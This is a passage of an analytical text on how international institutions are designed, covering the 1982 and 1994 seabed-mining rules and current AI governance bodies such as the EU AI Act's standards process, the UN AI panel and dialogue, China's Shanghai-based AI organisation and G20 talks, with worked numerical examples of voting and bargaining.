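Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized lumps of ore rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind". Developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77, wanted an international body to mine it on everyone's behalf, while the United States and other industrial countries wanted the body to license companies.

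The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea combined the two. It created an International Seabed Authority, with a mining arm called the Enterprise. A company that applied for a site had to survey an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or developing countries. Parents use the same rule when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. A company that divided the area into parts worth 60 and 40 would risk being left with the part worth 40.

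Other clauses were harder for industrial countries to accept. President Reagan refused to sign because he objected to compulsory sales of technology, limits on production, and a review procedure that could eventually impose amendments on countries that had rejected them. Britain and West Germany didn't sign either. Several industrial countries passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed to avoid overlapping claims.

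By November 1993, 60 states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Almost all were developing countries, so the Authority would have had very little money or technology. UN talks that began in 1990 led to a second agreement in July 1994, which rewrote the mining rules.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement | Who gained most from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
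| Paying for the Enterprise | Members lend half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee loans for the rest | No duty to fund a mine; the Enterprise starts through joint ventures | Industrial countries' taxpayers |
| Technology | Companies must sell theirs to the Enterprise on commercial terms if it can't buy it on the open market | No compulsory sale | Mining companies |
| Production | A ceiling protects mines on land | No ceiling; limits on subsidies and help for countries that suffer | Seabed miners and buyers of metal |
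| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | If consensus fails, usually two-thirds, with a veto for each "chamber" | Large consumers, investors and exporters |
| A reserved council seat | The largest consumer of the minerals | The country with the largest economy when the convention took effect | The United States |

Under the funding clause, if the first mine had cost a billion dollars, the United States, which then paid 25% of the UN's regular budget, would have had to lend $125 million without interest and guarantee another $125 million. Canada, a major nickel producer, had pressed for production limits alongside countries such as Zambia and Zaire, so the production ceiling did not simply set rich countries against poor ones.

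The new chambers give every group in them the same veto rule, but the rule helps small groups far more than large ones. Of the council's 36 members, four represent major consumers of the minerals, four represent major investors in seabed mining, and four represent major exporters. Each of these groups is a chamber, and a majority of any chamber can block a decision. If all 36 members vote, it normally takes 13 to defeat a two-thirds majority, but three consumer countries can now block a decision alone. The developing countries elected to the remaining seats form one large chamber. If it had 20 members, 11 would have to object, which is hardly easier than finding 13.

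The reserved seat is similar. The clause names no country, and anyone could apply it impartially. But it reserves the seat for the country that had the largest economy on a date in November 1994, so only the United States can qualify.

The conflict view predicts these revisions well. They answered the objections of countries that had money, technology and mining laws of their own, while developing countries had an Authority that couldn't afford to do much. Developing countries did keep the common-heritage principle and the reserved sites. The coordination view better explains why the industrial countries wanted a deal at all. A bank is unlikely to finance a mine if another country might license the same site to someone else, and the industrial countries also valued the convention's navigation rules.

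Other things had also changed between 1982 and 1994. Metal prices had been lower than investors had hoped, so developing countries were giving up a share of profits that looked remote. The Cold War had ended, and many governments now preferred markets to state enterprises. The phrase "market-oriented approaches" appears in the preamble to the 1994 agreement. We can't tell how much of the revision came from bargaining power and how much from changed opinions. We also can't compare the two sets of rules by their results, because nobody has yet run a commercial mine under either.

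### American licences outside the treaty

The United States signed the 1994 agreement and sat on the Authority's first council as a provisional member. But the Senate has never approved the convention, so provisional membership ended in 1998 and the United States can no longer claim the seat designed for it. It had obtained most of the changes it wanted without taking on the obligations.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under a 1980 US law, including for areas beyond national waters. Days later the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the US regulator changed its rules to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

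The company had first tried to work through the Authority, where it held exploration rights sponsored by Nauru and Tonga in areas that earlier applicants had surrendered under the cake-cutting rule. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 agreement that gave the council two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. The deadline passed in 2023 with the rules unfinished, and the council said mining shouldn't begin without them. The clause had looked very useful to miners, but it did little for them once enough governments were reluctant to apply it.

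American licensing partly resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power. The United States can promise not to license the same site to another American company, but it can't make the convention's roughly 170 parties respect the claim, and the convention forbids them to recognise mineral rights acquired outside its rules. The company can't easily avoid those countries either, since it has tested smelting its ore in Japan, which is a party.

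If lenders finance the mine, and countries such as Japan accept the ore, other companies will have good reason to seek American licences too. The Authority's rules would then bind mainly companies without a powerful government to sponsor them, as the conflict view predicts. If lenders and buyers stay away because the title is doubtful, that will show that the United States needs other countries' recognition more than its officials thought.

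## Value choices in today's AI governance institutions

Like the seabed-mining rules, most institutions for governing AI are too new to judge by their results. But we can examine their founding texts using the questions the drone rule raised: what people owe one another, whose interests count and how conflicts end. The European Union has passed a law backed by fines. The United Nations has appointed a scientific panel and started a regular meeting of governments, and China has launched a treaty organisation in Shanghai with 38 founding members.

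### "Judged to be acceptable"

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Some of its heaviest duties fall on companies that develop "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or marks exams. These companies must manage their systems' risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems. Regulators can fine a large company that fails to do so up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

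Under Article 9, once the company has taken its precautions, it may sell the system only if the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges the risk or how much is too much.

Engineers can't fill this gap by measuring more carefully. Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for jobs through a screening tool that wrongly rejects 4% of them, or 400 people. Spending another 300,000 euros on the tool would halve that number, at 1,500 euros for each wrongful rejection avoided. Whether that is too much depends on how bad it is to lose a fair chance at a job, and on who should pay to prevent it.

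It may also matter who the 400 wrongly rejected applicants are. The tool might wrongly reject 3% of the 9,000 applicants without a disability and 13% of the 1,000 with one (270 + 130 = 400). Another setting might wrongly reject 5% of each group. That would be 500 people, 100 more than before, but disabled applicants would no longer be more likely than others to be wrongly rejected. People who agree on all these figures can still disagree about which setting is acceptable.

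Medical device makers have worked with the term "acceptable risk" for years. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk for medical devices, leaves each manufacturer to set its own criteria for what is acceptable. The 2012 European edition came with a warning that following the standard wasn't enough to satisfy EU law. The law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the standard let them take cost into account.

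The AI Act is more specific about whose interests count. It aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights against the "harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". If a European company sells a hiring tool only in Brazil, the Act does not protect the applicants there. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national regulator, but the Act gives a wrongly rejected applicant no right to compensation. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers injury, property damage and data loss. It does not cover the loss of a job offer, so the applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

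### How a private standard becomes part of the law

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated broad requirements and left the details to standards. For AI, two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. Their members are national standards bodies. The European Commission explained the process in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the part of the law it covers.

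A company may prove its compliance without following the standard, but few will want the trouble, so the committee's reading of "acceptable" will usually be the one that matters. The committee could make the value judgement itself by writing a maximum error rate into the standard, or it could leave the judgement to each company by describing a procedure for setting a maximum and recording the reasons.

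The Commission has already rejected one international standard for a reason close to a value judgement. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, and companies had hoped to use it to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission found "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and ruled the standard unsuitable.

ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the EU AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to 200 reliable customers. The bank loses 50 euros of profit on each, or 10,000 euros in all. The customers each pay 1,000 euros more to borrow elsewhere, or 200,000 euros in all. A bank that considered only its own objectives would count a loss one-twentieth the size of its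 customers' loss. ISO/IEC 42001 also asks organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, so the two approaches differ less than this example suggests. Still, the Commission was right to check whose losses the definition covered, and the episode is some evidence that its supervision works.

### Who sits on the committee?

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that the committee had 143 members and that 55% of them worked for companies or consultancies. The Observatory later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee's work.

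A questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025 produced a different result. According to the Commission, the answers show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

Both could be right, depending on how consultants are classified. Suppose a committee has 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, public authorities and charities. Industry has 55% of the seats if the consultants are counted with the companies, but 40% if they are counted as independent. Knowing who the consultants' clients are would help to decide which description is better, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose them.

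Neither count is very reliable. The observatory had to work out affiliations itself and has a cause to argue, while a questionnaire can count only the people who answer it. Neither count shows who attends meetings and does the drafting. Better figures are hard to get because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Experts also agree to a code of conduct under which they reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" when passing on what they heard, unless they have consent or the information is in the official minutes. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all projects under way are confidential. The Commission, which has seven officials registered as observers, told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on whom the members represent.

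CEN and CENELEC (2025) defend their record by pointing out that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standards work. They have a reasonable case. EU law names four interests that deserve a voice in standards (small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers), and an organisation for each follows the committee. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group, and the trade unions lead the inclusiveness group. Anyone can comment on a finished draft in a public consultation.

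The EU also helps pay for this. Its grants average 1.37 million euros a year for the consumer organisation, 833,000 for the environmental one and 366,000 for the trade unions. The small-business organisation received 1.65 million. But this money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery, and the trade unions' share might pay for four employees. The Commission accepts that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process, and it describes the environmental group as mostly watching the AI work from outside.

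The Commission defends the role of industry more directly. Companies have much of the knowledge needed to write technical specifications, and they are also the main users of those specifications. The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude anyone employed by an AI developer.

This is a good argument against excluding people with an interest, but Corporate Europe Observatory had also asked for each expert's employer to be published, which would exclude nobody. The Commission replied that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, since they and their members earn money from selling standards. It also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests.

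In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that these standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it held that the public has an overriding interest in free access to them. The Commission accepts both rulings but points out that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it. On this reading, people gain the right to see a standard at about the time it becomes hardest to change. The public consultation comes earlier, but Büthe and Mattli's findings suggest that even then it is late to have much influence.

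### Speed, delay and who waits

JTC 21 is badly behind schedule, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed it up. A small drafting group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then did well in its public consultation, the organisations could publish it without a formal vote, and would address the consultation comments in the next version of the standard.

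The standard could therefore come into use with a serious fault that a trade union had found during the consultation. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that working groups would still see each draft and that the exception was temporary. They were in a difficult position, because waiting for everyone's agreement also leaves people without protection.

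Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists the status of the drafts as of July 2026. For some drafts, the right-hand column below gives a question that the draft's subject raises and that no test could answer.

| Standard | Stage in July 2026 | A question for somebody's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved in a formal vote, so the shortcut wasn't used; publication expected that summer | How much paperwork should a small firm have to do? |
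| Risk management | In public consultation | Which risks may a company leave its customers to bear? |
| Logging | In public consultation | Should the records let a rejected applicant find out why? |
| Bias | With the Commission; consultation expected in September | Which groups of people must a company compare? |
| Data quality | With the Commission; consultation expected in September | How many people may the data leave out? |

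CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several are now due by April 2027, and that the Commission is drafting its own guidelines in case they are delayed further.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, attributes the proposal to late standards, the slow appointment of national regulators and a wish to reduce the burden on companies. Parliament and member states approved the amendments in July 2026. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for high-risk AI built into products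 such as lifts or medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE had argued for delay. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) pointed out that companies could not realistically comply while standards, guidance and enforcement authorities were missing. This is a fair argument about coordination. If 500 companies each guess what the law requires, they will spend money on 500 different answers, and regulators will have to assess all of them.

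But the delay harms other people. If the rules would prevent 1,000 wrongful rejections a month, a 16-month delay means 16,000 more. The EU could have shared the burden differently, for example by requiring companies to keep records from 2026 and delaying fines until the standards were ready. The delay also weakens one incentive to finish the standards. Companies on the committee that want legal certainty have reason to hurry, while those that expect the rules to cost them money gain from every extra month. Nothing in the record shows that anyone stalled on purpose.

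### Companies that set their own limits

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines partly by their "significant impact on the Union market". In July 2025 independent experts appointed by the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

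Under that chapter, signatories must explain how they will decide "whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable".

1. The company identifies the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached.
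3. It decides which tiers are acceptable given its safeguards, and adds a margin for error.
4. It tests the model and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
5. It reports its criteria and reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The company therefore chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own model has passed. Suppose two companies measure how often their models help a novice complete a dangerous laboratory task. One sets its limit at 20% and the other at 50%. If both models score 35%, the first company must hold its model back and the second may release its own. Both companies have applied their own criteria correctly, even though the two models pose the same danger to potential victims of an attack.

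There are good reasons for this arrangement. In 2025 nobody knew which tests would still be informative a year later, and companies knew more than regulators about their models. A fixed number in the code might soon have become too strict or too lax. Because companies must write down their criteria, the AI Office can also compare them and ask the second company why it tolerates more than twice as much as the first.

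Under the code, setting the threshold is still a value judgment. A company that sets its limit at 50% has decided how much danger other people should accept in return for the model's benefits, many of which go to the company. Most of the people in danger have no part in the decision, and the company may not even consider those outside the EU, since its duty concerns systemic risks "at Union level". Viruses and computer worms cross borders, so Europeans can rarely protect themselves from these risks without protecting others too. This is less true of manipulation, which a company could test for in the EU's official languages and ignore in others.

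### Forty scientists and a recorded vote

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, and a global dialogue among governments (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Neither body can impose fines. Each year the panel must summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any. The resolution doesn't cover military uses.

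The Secretary-General picks the 40 members from an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. The Secretary-General must look for expertise, a range of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. UN employees can't serve, members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation.

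The limit of two members per country is a judgement about whose views should count. The United States and China develop most of the leading models, but together they can have only four of the 40 seats. A panel chosen only by machine learning publications would probably have many more members from those two countries. A panel that reflected population would have about 14 members from India and China, instead of the four that the limit allows. Each method of selection treats a different group equally, whether researchers, citizens or nations.

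In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members of the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of its 193 members didn't vote. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. In the debate, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

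The panel has no power to regulate anything, so the objection is weak if taken literally. It makes more sense as a worry about influence, since governments that want to restrict AI could cite an official UN assessment, much as they cite reports on climate science. The United States has the most to lose from restrictions, which gives it reason to oppose the panel. It also needs the panel less, because it has many of the best-informed researchers. The conflict view fits the American vote well, but it doesn't explain nearly as well why other countries with large AI industries supported the panel, including South Korea and Israel, which joined an EU statement welcoming it.

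Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member. Its representative said the Russian nominee's close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Since the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not reject one without rejecting the rest. It did at least know the nominee's name and could put its objection on the record, whereas someone with a similar concern about an expert on JTC 21 would first have to find out who the expert worked for.

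China and the United Kingdom welcomed the panel but wanted different things from it. China asked it to make capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran and the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, made similar points. The United Kingdom asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

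China's request was mainly about whose problems the panel studies, and Britain's was about how its members settle disagreements. A panel could satisfy both requests, but neither is neutral. If 40 part-time members spend a month studying access to computing power, they have a month less for dangerous capabilities. The procedure matters just as much. Suppose 25 members think a risk is serious and 15 don't. Majority voting would produce a warning, while requiring everyone to agree on every sentence would produce something vaguer or nothing. The panel could also report the split, which would tell readers more but make the summary less quotable.

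The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, promises a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that assesses the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. This is a sensible aim, but deciding what is "undue", like deciding what is "acceptable", requires a value judgement. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we want more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

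Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses. They could report a probability and let other people decide what to do. The panel can follow this advice for some questions, and probably should. But it will often have no agreed probability to report, and it must still decide which unlikely dangers to include in a short summary. A member who thinks a false alarm would set back growth in poor countries by years will choose differently from one who thinks a missed warning could be fatal.

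### A dialogue that ends in a summary

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first session in Geneva over two days in July 2026, after months of consultations. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes the 18-page summary that the co-chairs published on 8 September. The co-chairs wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", and child protection stood out among the recurring themes. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on the most important subjects.

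Ending with a summary by the chairs avoids the bargaining that a joint declaration would involve. Because no government can veto a sentence, the two chairs have some influence over which themes look like points of agreement. But governments haven't committed themselves to the summary and can ignore it if they dislike it, which limits what anyone can gain from that influence.

The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, sees a tension in including every country, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. Protecting children may be an easy subject to agree on because nobody wants to oppose it. Disagreement would start over details, such as whether a company must verify every user's age, which protects some children but reduces adults' privacy.

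### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organisation is independent, follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and aims to steer AI in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction" for all humanity. It also upholds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a phrase Chinese diplomats have long used about the Belt and Road programme of investment abroad.

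The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which draws on a Reuters report, names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States did not sign, and the list seems to include no EU member. CCTV News' *More Countries Sign the Agreement on Establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

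Russia followed later that month. Kazakov (2026), in *Agreement on the Creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted*, notes that Russia's foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government. This suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the state that keeps the official record of who has joined. The role gives China little power by itself, because it is mostly clerical and international law requires a depositary to act impartially.

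Voting rules would matter much more, and the ministry's summary doesn't mention them. Suppose all 38 members take part and China pays 60% of the budget. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, China needs 19 other members to pass a proposal. If votes are proportional to contributions, China can decide everything alone. If every decision needs consensus, China can block any proposal, but so can every other member, including Dominica, which signed on 30 July. All three rules are compatible with "extensive consultation". As the nuclear agency's board showed, a country can have good reason to care about such rules even when it shares the organisation's aims.

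Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi described the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South". China says the organisation's priorities will be practical cooperation and building poorer countries' abilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the founding and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. A government with few AI researchers and little computing power may well find an organisation that offers training and technology more useful than one that supervises models the government could never build.

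RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists more specific functions, including harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The RCC is an association of communications authorities, mainly from former Soviet states, and is not a detached observer, since six of its members are among the founders. Harmonising standards and making systems work together involve more than coordination, because somebody's standard has to be the common one, and Chinese companies would gain if it were theirs. Supporting open source is also a choice. It gives poorer countries models they can run and adapt without permission, and it suits Chinese developers that already publish theirs. It also means that nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

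So far, a country that stays out of the organisation loses some offers of help but keeps everything it had. That doesn't look like Gruber's trade bloc, which left outsiders worse off and so pushed them to join. The position of outsiders would change if members began to require products to meet standards that outsiders had no part in writing.

### Sharing a test without sharing a pass mark

| | EU AI Act, its standards and its code | UN panel and Dialogue | Shanghai organisation |
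|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes what? | Companies must keep risks acceptable or face fines | The panel owes governments a yearly report; governments owe nothing specific | Members promise to cooperate |
| Whose interests count? | Mainly those of people in the EU | Those of all UN members, outside military matters | All humanity in its aims, developing countries in its priorities |
| How do conflicts end? | Regulators and courts decide cases; standards bodies seek consensus and can vote | The Assembly votes on members; the Dialogue's chairs write a summary | The official summary doesn't cover this |

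Despite these differences, all three could use the same methods for testing AI systems, and the coordination view fits this case well. Suppose 30 countries each want to know how often a model helps with cyberattacks, and each requires its own test at a cost of 2 million dollars. The developer pays 60 million. If the countries agree on one test, the developer pays 2 million, and each government can compare its results with everyone else's. Few governments would care much which of several equally good tests they used.

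Countries can agree on a test without agreeing on what counts as a pass. If a model scores 35, a country that allows scores below 50 can admit it, and one that allows only scores below 30 can refuse it. Neither has to pay for a separate test or accept the other's view of how much danger is tolerable. Much of the trouble over the EU's standards comes from asking a single committee to decide both how to measure danger and how much to allow.

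A safety test shared by several governments can still leave some people out. In 2025, a network of government AI safety institutes tried out common tests in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. An English-only test would have been cheaper and just as easy to agree on, but it would have missed the weaker safeguards in other languages.

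## Who should design AI governance institutions

Whoever designs an institution can affect which problems it detects, such as weaker AI safeguards in languages other than English, and who benefits from it. The four main candidates are everyone, by consent; experts; the governments and companies with the power to act; and the people the rules will affect.

### The price of everyone's consent

Giving every country a veto ensures that none can have a rule forced on it. James Buchanan and his fellow economist Gordon Tullock examine the drawback of this protection in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule for future decisions. If more people have to agree, that person will lose less from being outvoted, but everyone will spend more time and effort reaching agreement. The best rule minimizes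 the total burden from both.

The table uses invented numbers to apply this to one of 20 countries setting up an AI body. A routine decision might be what format an accident report should take, and a grave one whether to halt a company's work.

| Countries that must agree | Cost of reaching agreement | Cost of being outvoted, routine | Total, routine | Cost of being outvoted, grave | Total, grave |
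|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 100 |
| 14 | 18 | 15 | 33 | 60 | 78 |
| 17 | 40 | 6 | 46 | 25 | 65 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

This country would want to require 14 votes for routine decisions and 17 for serious ones. Buchanan and Tullock gave simple majorities no special status, and expected people to want stricter rules where a vote could take away their rights. They also compared these totals with the harm people do to one another when there is no collective rule. If that harm would come to 60, the country is better off making routine decisions collectively when the rule requires 11, 14 or 17 votes, but not when it requires 20.

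Agreement becomes much harder to reach as the number of votes required approaches unanimity, because members can hold out. As another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains, under unanimity the others need every member's vote, so each member can demand the whole gain in return for its own. When 14 votes are enough, the others can turn to a more reasonable country.

Self-interested people might agree on a fair rule if they don't know what position they will be in when it applies. Suppose two countries must choose between a rule that gives 9 units of benefit to the leader in AI and 1 to the follower, and a rule that gives each of them 6. A country with an even chance of leading expects 5 from the first rule, so it prefers the second. It would prefer the first only if its chance of leading were above 62.5%. This is an argument for founding AI institutions before anyone knows who will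 lead.

It may already be too late for countries to agree on AI governance institutions before they know whom the rules will favor. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that their theory has "little relevance" where society is sharply divided and one coalition already has a clear advantage. Countries know that the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

A recent example of what consent produces is the statement that ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, adopted in September 2026. It supports pro-innovation policy frameworks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that members favoured existing regulators over new AI watchdogs but still differed over safety. China and Russia also agreed, according to The Star's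 *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

Washington had wanted this result. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan 2026), a White House official had said beforehand that the US would press members not to create new oversight bodies. A unanimity rule favors a government that wants no new body, because it also gets that outcome if the talks fail. A veto does not protect people harmed by unregulated AI, because it can only block new oversight.

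### Harder bargaining over longer deals

Political scientists who see institutions as coordination tools usually think a long future helps cooperation, since a state that cares about future dealings has more reason to keep its word. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that a long future can also make agreements harder to reach, because the longer an agreement will last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms.

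Suppose each of two states would get 6 a year from its own version of an AI treaty and 4 from its rival's, and loses 1 a year while there is no treaty. A state that holds out therefore gives up 5 a year compared with accepting its rival's version, and gains an extra 2 a year if its own version is adopted. A state that discounts the future at 10% a year values that extra income at 20 (2/0.10), while a more patient state that discounts at 5% values it at 40.

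In Fearon's model, each state concedes just often enough to leave the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. Impatient states therefore concede at a rate of 25% a year (0.25 × 20 = 5), and patient ones at 12.5%. Since either state might concede, the average delay is two years for the impatient states and four for the patient ones. On average, the delay cancels out what a state could gain by winning, so neither does better than if it had conceded on the first day.

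Fearon found some support for this in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, negotiators made the key concessions only when the US president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. The arms race of the 1950s is a closer parallel to AI. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has the same reason to wait.

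This evidence is only suggestive. Fearon couldn't measure leaders' patience directly, and records of negotiations leave out the treaties that nobody tried to negotiate because nobody expected the other side to comply.

If AI institutions will last, the two theories conflict on whether to found them early. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, expects them to last, because new institutions are hard to change and limit what governments can do later. A government that believes this should bargain hard over the first text, even if it doesn't yet know whether it will lead.

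A temporary agreement would discourage delay by leaving less to hold out for. If the treaty lasted only five years, the extra 2 a year would be worth less than 10. The risk of exclusion also discourages delay. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area without Britain. This threat works only against a country the others can do without, and an AI treaty without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers.

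### Experts and two kinds of error

AI may be changing too quickly for treaty conferences, and most delegates couldn't tell a good safety test from a bad one. Experts could revise technical limits in weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has the necessary expertise. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that its leaders, in a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November 2026, wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, a judgement few ministers could have reached alone.

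Anyone who sets a safety limit has to weigh the risk of approving dangerous models against the risk of refusing safe ones. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and experts can refuse any model that scores above a limit on a test.

| Refuse models scoring above | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 4 |
| 40 | 1 | 20 |

Lowering the limit from 60 to 40 stops two additional dangerous models but also blocks 16 additional safe ones. This is worthwhile only if approving a dangerous model is more than eight times as bad as refusing a safe one. Testing can improve the figures in the table, but it can't determine how much worse one error is than the other.

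A legislature could supply it and leave the rest to experts, as Li's division of labour suggests. This would work fairly well if the figures were reliable, but nobody knows how many of the 100 models are dangerous, so a cautious expert and an optimistic one will interpret the same test result differently. The legislature would also need to know whether the refused models would have helped to discover medicines or only to write advertisements.

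Buchanan and Tullock noticed that if the common good were easy to identify, and people acted to promote it, it could be rational to let one person decide everything. They thought the case for slower democratic procedures depended on people having different interests. The argument for leaving AI to experts is similarly strongest where everyone wants the same thing, such as a test that gives the same result when repeated.

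### Governments and companies with the power to act

The best argument for letting leading states and companies design the rules is that a rule for advanced AI does little good if the main developers ignore it. They have the information and can enforce what they agree on, and a small group should reach agreement sooner than 193 countries would.

Britain is trying a version of this through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

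- AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

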